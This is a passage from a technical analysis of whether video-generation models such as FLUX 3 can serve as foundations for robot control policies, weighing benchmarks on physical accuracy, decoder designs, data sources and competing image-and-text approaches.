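Black Forest Labs' experiment shows that pretraining was indispensable when the only robot data was DROID, the collection of real-world recordings. But the comparison was with a network with no pretraining, and pretraining on images and text would presumably have helped too. The 11.6% is also far below the finished model's 42.9%. Much of the remaining gain probably came from the additional video with actions, which would agree with NVIDIA's result, although other parts of the recipe may also have changed.

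Runway found that an hour of web video helped about as much in pretraining as an hour of robot video, a more encouraging result for anyone hoping to replace robot recordings with ordinary video. But increasing the video from 10 hours to 1,000 reduced the final placement error only from about 18 cm to about 16 cm, still far too large to put a foam cover in a slot. The experiment can't show whether web video would work equally well as a substitute in a policy precise enough for factory work.

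Yuan and colleagues, whose Fast-WAM results showed a benefit from the video loss, also tested whether the policy needs to generate video while controlling the robot. Skipping video generation reduced performance much less than removing the video loss. This supports FLUX-mimic's design, which trains on both losses but never produces a finished video on the robot. It also suggests that FLUX 3 Action may be spending computing time on future frames it doesn't strictly need, at least for familiar tasks.

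None of these experiments compares a video backbone with an image-and-text backbone of the same size, trained with the same amount of data and compute. Pai and colleagues' comparison of mimic-video with their own VLA comes closer, but it held only the robot data equal, not the compute or backbone size.

### Still images and purpose-built video models

Researchers have also asked whether the backbone needs to generate video. *ImageWAM* replaces the video generator with an image editor, a model that changes a picture according to an instruction. An action expert then reads the editor's internal features, much as in FLUX-mimic.

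One of the editors is FLUX.2, the image-only generation before FLUX 3, in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The smallest editing network, from Ovis-U1, has 1.1 billion parameters and is still competitive in many of the tests. An image editor takes less computation to run than a video generator because it produces one picture instead of a series of frames.

The idea makes sense for a task like moving a cup, where a picture of the cup in its new place contains most of the information the robot needs. It is less convincing for a cable that has to go behind one bracket before it reaches the next, because a picture of the finished task may not show the order of the movements. ImageWAM's tests include LIBERO and RoboTwin, whose tasks are mostly of the simpler kind. The results make it harder to attribute a robot's success to video without also testing an image editor, but they don't establish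 that an image editor could replace FLUX 3 for seals and cables.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, object to content generators for the opposite reason. They want a model that learns from video, but consider generators made for digital content "inherently inadequate" for physical environments. Such generators are slow, they compress video in a way that preserves appearance more than physical structure, and they don't learn from ordinary video how actions change the world. They also usually process all the frames of a clip at once, so earlier frames can draw on later ones, whereas a robot has only past frames to use.

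Their model, LingBot-VA 2.0, therefore trains from scratch with robot control in mind. Each predicted stretch of video depends only on what came before it. To learn something about actions from video without recorded commands, the system compares neighbouring frames and compresses the change between them into a short code:

ℓₜ = q(zₜ, zₜ₊₁)

ẑₜ₊₁ = f(zₜ, ℓₜ)

Here zₜ is the compressed frame at time *t*, *q* is the network that produces the code ℓₜ, and *f* is a network that reconstructs the next frame from the current one and the code. The code is much smaller than a frame, so it can't store the whole next frame and has to encode what changed. In a video of a thumb pressing a seal into a groove, that would be mainly the movement of the thumb and the seal. The code isn't a motor command, so the model still needs demonstrations from the robot it will control, but the researchers report that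 10 to 15 are enough for it to adapt.

FLUX-mimic addresses some of these objections. Self-Flow gives the backbone's features more structure, and running the backbone for a single denoising step makes it fast enough to control a robot. But FLUX-mimic has no equivalent of the action codes, so it can learn from mimic's glove recordings what happens to a part but not which movement caused it.

LingBot-VA 2.0 beat π0.5 by a substantial margin in simulation and on physical robots, which shows that a purpose-built model can work well. But it changed the video compression, the order in which frames influence one another, the network design and the way the robot runs the model, so the result does not show that a content generator with the same data and computing power would have done worse.

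## Do content creation and robot control share one foundation model?

Black Forest Labs describes FLUX 3 as a model of how the world behaves, with content creation and robot control as two uses for it. "The same backbone carries both," the company writes. It argues that a generator can't make realistic video without learning how objects behave, and that a small network can read that knowledge from the generator's features. It also argues that robot actions resemble sound, because both are small signals closely tied to the picture. It concludes that a video model can learn to predict actions without any lasting loss of video quality.

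### Three meanings of "one foundation"

"One foundation" can mean that both models were trained with the same recipe, that both started from the same pretrained weights, or that a single set of weights does both jobs.

A company that shares only the training recipe between its video and robot models saves on research but pays for pretraining twice. If it shares the starting weights, it pays for pretraining once, but has to retrain and retest the robot model to benefit from a better video generator. With a single set of weights, every update meant to improve video generation would also change how the robot moves, so a factory would have to check the robot again each time.

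| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Self-Flow improved both generation and simulated robot control | Same recipe |
| FLUX-mimic, November version | Same starting weights |
| FLUX 3 Action | Same starting weights |
| FLUX-mimic with a frozen backbone, July | One backbone for both jobs, plus a separate decoder |
| FLUX 3 with action prediction added | One set of weights for both jobs |

The November version of FLUX-mimic doesn't show that one set of weights can both create content and control robots, because policy training changes the backbone. The robots in those tests therefore ran a modified version of the video generator. Chisari and colleagues note that the backbone can still predict video after this training, but the video it trains on at that stage shows robots handling car parts. They don't report whether it could still generate a film scene with dialogue. Black Forest Labs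 also presents FLUX-mimic as a specialised model built from FLUX 3, not as FLUX 3 itself.

Independent research supports the value of starting a robot policy from weights trained for content creation. *TAPESTRY* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turned CogVideoX-2B, a general text-to-video generator, into a robot policy and compared it with the same network trained from scratch. Both versions learned from demonstrations of one group of LIBERO tasks and from video, without action data, of four other groups. On those four groups, the pretrained version succeeded in 76% of attempts and the version trained from scratch in 58%. With 400 attempts per version, this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

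### Does realistic video require knowledge of physics?

According to Black Forest Labs, a video model "has no choice but to learn contact, motion, weight, cause and effect", because a mistake in any of them looks wrong. Tests show that leading generators can produce impressive video and still make many such mistakes.

*Physion-Eval* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested five video generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, by having them continue real clips from the first frame and a description. Human reviewers found at least one physical error in 83.3% of the third-person videos and 93.5% of the first-person ones. The first-person clips came from kitchen recordings of actions such as grasping, cutting and pouring, so they are the closer match to robot work. The study selected clips with clear physical interactions, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary footage.

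Untrained viewers also noticed many of these errors, so Black Forest Labs is right that bad physics often looks wrong. But the training loss doesn't measure what a viewer would notice. Zhang, Jing and colleagues argue that the loss rewards consistent appearance and doesn't enforce physical constraints. They also argue that web video contains many common motions and cinematic edits but few clean views of physical interactions.

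A generated frame can be wrong about whether the robot is holding a part, yet the error would barely change a loss averaged over the whole frame. For example, if a fingertip stops just short of a seal, leaving a gap of 5 by 40 pixels, the gap covers about 0.02% of a 720p frame (200 of 921,600 pixels).

Appearance and physics can also improve separately. Earlier benchmarks, such as VideoPhy-2 from 2025, relied on people or AI models to judge whether a video looked plausible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, instead used specialised vision models to measure quantities such as position, speed and momentum wherever possible. On a scale up to 100, three of the generators scored as follows when they worked from text:

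| Generator | Following the prompt | Visual quality | Mechanics and conservation laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 | 68.4 | 30.0 |
| Wan2.2 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 20.5 |
| Wan2.1 | 64.8 | 63.4 | 24.8 |

The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 30.0 doesn't mean 30% of the physics was correct. Comparisons within a column are more reliable. Seedance 2.5 scored highest of the six generators on all three measures, which suggests that appearance and physics often improve together. However, Wan2.2 followed prompts better and looked better than its predecessor but scored lower on mechanics.

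A high score in one area of physics may also hide a failure in another. *PhyGround* (2026) gives the example of a video in which liquid flows plausibly while some of it vanishes.

Generated robot videos contain similar errors. Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *RoboProbe*, had people label 761 of them for five kinds of error, including these two:

| Generator | Built for | Object moves without plausible contact | Object passes through a solid surface | Average of all five kinds |
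|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | Robots and other physical AI | 19.7% | 10.5% | 28.1% |
| ABot-PhysWorld | Robots and other physical AI | 36.9% | 14.6% | 34.6% |
| Cosmos 2.5 | Robots and other physical AI | 43.2% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | General video | 44.8% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| Wan2.2 5B | General video | 80.5% | 53.1% | 66.0% |

Black Forest Labs can reasonably reply that a robot doesn't need a perfect simulator. FLUX-mimic predicts only 1.6 seconds ahead, while *PVBench* tested ten-second clips. FLUX-mimic also gets new camera images about every half-second, so it can correct a wrong prediction before the error grows. The mimic-video model controlled real robots well even though its backbone belongs to the same NVIDIA family as Cosmos 2.5, and models in that family still generate videos in which objects move before anything touches them.

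The benchmarks are therefore compatible with the idea that video teaches a model useful physics, but "no choice" is too strong, because a generator can become commercially competitive despite large gaps in its knowledge of forces and materials. Nobody has published FLUX 3's results on any of these three benchmarks.

### Can a small decoder read out that knowledge?

The evidence for this step is stronger. Pai and colleagues achieved almost perfect control by giving a small decoder features from real future video, and in July FLUX-mimic could still do the kitting task with its backbone frozen.

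Neither backbone was purely a content generator, though. NVIDIA makes its Cosmos models for robots and other physical AI, and FLUX-mimic's backbone may already have been trained on video of the kitting task. These results don't show that a small decoder could get robot actions from a generator trained only on films and web clips.

Collins and colleagues object to separate decoders altogether. A new decoder has to learn control from scratch and can't use the backbone's own weights, so they feed actions into the backbone as if each were a small patch of video:

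xᵢ = φ( LN( W · aᵢ ) )

Here aᵢ is one robot action, a list of 20 numbers. The matrix *W* expands it to 64 numbers, the size of one compressed video patch. LN rescales those numbers to match the average and spread of the backbone's usual input, and φ is the backbone's existing input layer for video. *W* has 64 × 20 = 1,280 parameters and is the only new part of the 2-billion-parameter network.

On a physical two-armed robot, this policy succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts at three household-style tasks. This suggests that video weights can process actions directly with only a small addition to the model, although training also changed the rest of the backbone. Performance also depended heavily on the format of the actions. In a shorter simulated test, removing the rescaling cut success from 58% to 33%, and bypassing the video input layer made training break down.

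### Are actions like sound?

Black Forest Labs points out that sound makes up less than 0.5% of the tokens in a 720p video. Actions probably make up an even smaller share. With the compression used in *TAPESTRY*, one second of 720p video at 24 frames per second would produce 21,600 tokens. Fifteen actions would add 15 tokens, or about 0.07%.

A signal with few tokens can still be hard to predict. Sound usually follows from what the picture shows, as when a part hits the floor, but much of what determines a good action, such as how hard a finger presses, is invisible to a camera. Sound might reveal some of this, as when a clip clicks into place, but Chisari and colleagues don't list sound among FLUX-mimic's inputs. Even so, the model's results with control units suggest that vision is often enough.

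Actions also change what the model sees next. If a generator puts a footstep slightly too early, the rest of the film stays the same. If a robot knocks a foam cover sideways, every later image shows a scene that may be missing from its demonstrations. A 20-second task takes about 38 of FLUX-mimic's half-second cycles. If each cycle had a 1% chance of an error from which the robot couldn't recover, it would finish only about 68% of attempts:

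0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68

A soundtrack with one flawed half-second in 38 might pass unnoticed.

Black Forest Labs could reasonably answer that a model trained on video and actions together can learn the consequences of its actions, and that new camera images let it correct mistakes. But the demonstrations still have to include enough mistakes and recoveries to show those consequences, and video of skilled workers mostly shows tasks going well.

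*TAPESTRY* reveals a more technical difference. Natural video is full of fine detail, whereas robot movements are smooth. Collins and colleagues found that 95% of the variation in their video was below about 2 cycles per second, compared with 0.35 for actions. They measured jitter by comparing each action with its neighbours:

jitterᵢ = ‖ aᵢ₊₁ − 2aᵢ + aᵢ₋₁ ‖

For a steady movement such as 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, the result is zero. For 0.10, 0.15, 0.14, it is 0.06. Jitter rose with further denoising, even when the researchers gave the model correctly noised versions of real actions. They conclude that a video model learns to add fine detail in its last denoising steps and still does so when it outputs movements. Their policy avoids this by using a single denoising step.

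FLUX-mimic has a separate action expert that has never learned to generate video, which should protect it from this problem. A version of FLUX 3 that predicts actions with the same weights as video might be more exposed. FLUX 3 Action's good results in simulation show that joint prediction can work, but video and actions are less alike than the comparison with sound suggests.

### Does learning actions cost anything?

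To test the last step, Black Forest Labs added action prediction to FLUX 3's training in a large-scale run and had people rate videos the model generated from text or from a starting image. The ratings fell by up to 10% at first. After 3,500 training steps, they were back at their previous level, and the model could also predict actions.

This is the best available evidence that one set of weights can do both jobs, and the recovery is encouraging. The company's explanation is that the model needed a short time to fit actions into what it already knew. But the account leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the result:

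- how well the model controlled a robot, or how accurately it predicted recorded actions
- where the actions came from, and what share of the training data they made up
- how large the model was, and how much data it processed in each step
- how many people rated how many videos, and the margin of error
- whether sound and still images recovered as well
- how the model would have scored after the same extra training without actions

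The first omission is the most serious. A network could keep its video quality by learning actions badly, so a test of shared weights has to measure both abilities in the same model. Black Forest Labs fine-tuned FLUX 3 Action for a particular robot, so its scores don't fill this gap and support only the claim about starting weights.

The last omission could hide a loss in quality. The company plotted each series of ratings relative to its own starting level. If the extra training would have raised ratings by 4% without actions, a model trained with actions that only returned to its starting level would be almost 4% worse than it could have been.

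Overall ratings might also recover while physical accuracy does not. Running a physics benchmark before and after the change would be an easy way to check. Accuracy could equally improve, since a model that learns which movement causes which result might generate more realistic physics.

### How much does targeted footage explain?

FLUX-mimic's success may instead come mainly from training on video of hands and robots handling objects. FLUX 3's training included plenty of such footage, and mimic added its own recordings of the benchmark tasks. If so, robot control relies mainly on what the network learned about manipulation, and the network's ability to generate film is incidental.

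The *RoboProbe* results fit this explanation. On average, the three models built for robots and other physical AI made fewer errors than both general video generators. But the models also differ in size and design, and HunyuanVideo 1.5 made almost as few errors as Cosmos 2.5.

*TAPESTRY* offers a more controlled comparison. Training the policy without the large collection of extra video reduced its successes on the physical robot from 28 of 30 to 20 of 30, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. On tasks with unfamiliar objects, positions or movements, successes fell from 10 of 15 to none. In one of these tasks, the full model placed a toy brick on a wooden boomerang in all five attempts, although neither object appeared in any robot demonstration. Most of the named datasets in the video collection show robots or people handling things, so the experiment supports training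 on targeted footage at least as much as on general video.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of manipulation footage directly, keeping the robot data fixed while increasing first-person human recordings from 1% to 100% of a collection of about 1,850 hours. For a model based on a video generator, the error in predicting wrist position on a real robot's recordings fell by 18.8%. The success rate in simulation rose from 39.6% to 45.4%, but with 240 attempts, a gain of that size could be due to chance.

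The extra footage did not consistently improve predictions of finger movements, so a robot with dexterous hands like mimic's may learn where to reach from human video more easily than how to grip. The footage also included estimated hand positions, which the models learned to predict as actions. Because mimic's glove recordings lack these labels, they might help even less with control.

But targeted footage can only be part of the explanation. CogVideoX's pretraining gave *TAPESTRY* its 18-point gain, and in its small experiment, Runway found an hour of web video about as useful as an hour of robot video. When Yuan, Guo and colleagues replaced a 14-billion-parameter video backbone with a less capable 5-billion-parameter one, the model gained much less from additional human footage. General pretraining may therefore make targeted footage more useful.

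### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Black Forest Labs and mimic could train four backbones with the same design and computing budget:

| Backbone | General video | Manipulation footage | Video of the test task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

They would then train each policy on the same two hours of demonstrations for the test task and run about 100 rollouts per policy. Testing each backbone both frozen and trainable would show how much it had learned before robot training.

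If A performed almost as well as C, most of the benefit would come from general video. If B performed almost as well as C, most of it would come from the manipulation footage. If A and B both fell well short of C, the robot would need the combination. The gap between C and D would measure how much a customer gains by filming the job in advance.

Repeating FLUX 3's full training four times would be extremely expensive. The companies could start with small models, as the Self-Flow paper did. Comparing only C and D would also cost less, but it wouldn't answer the question about general video.

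### The best case for other foundations

Supporters of VLAs can also claim a shared foundation. *IronMind* (2026) describes image-and-text backbones as a standard starting point for general-purpose robot policies. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that π0.5 trained on robot demonstrations alongside tasks about the meaning of scenes and other image-and-text data. Image-and-text training helps a robot understand which part an operator wants and why. Video of moving objects may teach this less directly.

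Their strongest argument is that drawing a scene and acting in it require different information. A video generator must preserve the difference between a human hand and a robot hand to draw the right one. A policy trained on both may perform better if it ignores that difference and relies on the movement they share.

Yuan, Guo and colleagues found some evidence for this. They measured how far apart a model's features were for human and robot images:

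R = distance between the average human and robot features ÷ spread within each group

As the researchers added human footage, *R* fell in their VLA but not consistently in their video-based model. The VLA also gained more from the footage. On simulated robot recordings, its wrist-position prediction error fell by 14.6%, compared with 9.6% for the video-based model. The VLA also improved more on real recordings, but by a smaller margin. The researchers suggest that predicting pixels diverts a model from control and may limit what it gains from more data.

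If that trend continued, VLAs could overtake video-based models as human recordings become plentiful. The video-based model was still ahead in this study, with 45.4% success in simulation against 43.8% for the VLA, but such a small lead could be due to chance, and its backbone was more than three times as large.

A model could instead learn from video without learning to predict its pixels. Yuan, Guo and colleagues cite *EgoWAM*, a study in which predicting visual features or three-dimensional motion transferred better to two-armed robot tasks than predicting pixels. Such a model would keep much of video's value for robots, but it couldn't generate video.

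Other researchers divide the work between models. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses a video model to plan the visible motion and a separate decoder for each robot to produce the commands. In *Veo-Act*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that methods based on video models often lack the precision and quick responses needed for dexterous work. In their system, a video generator plans the movement and a VLA takes over for the close interaction. This combination outperformed the VLA alone in unfamiliar and complex scenes. A factory robot built like Veo-Act would still benefit from a content generator, but it would depend on a second foundation model when handling parts.
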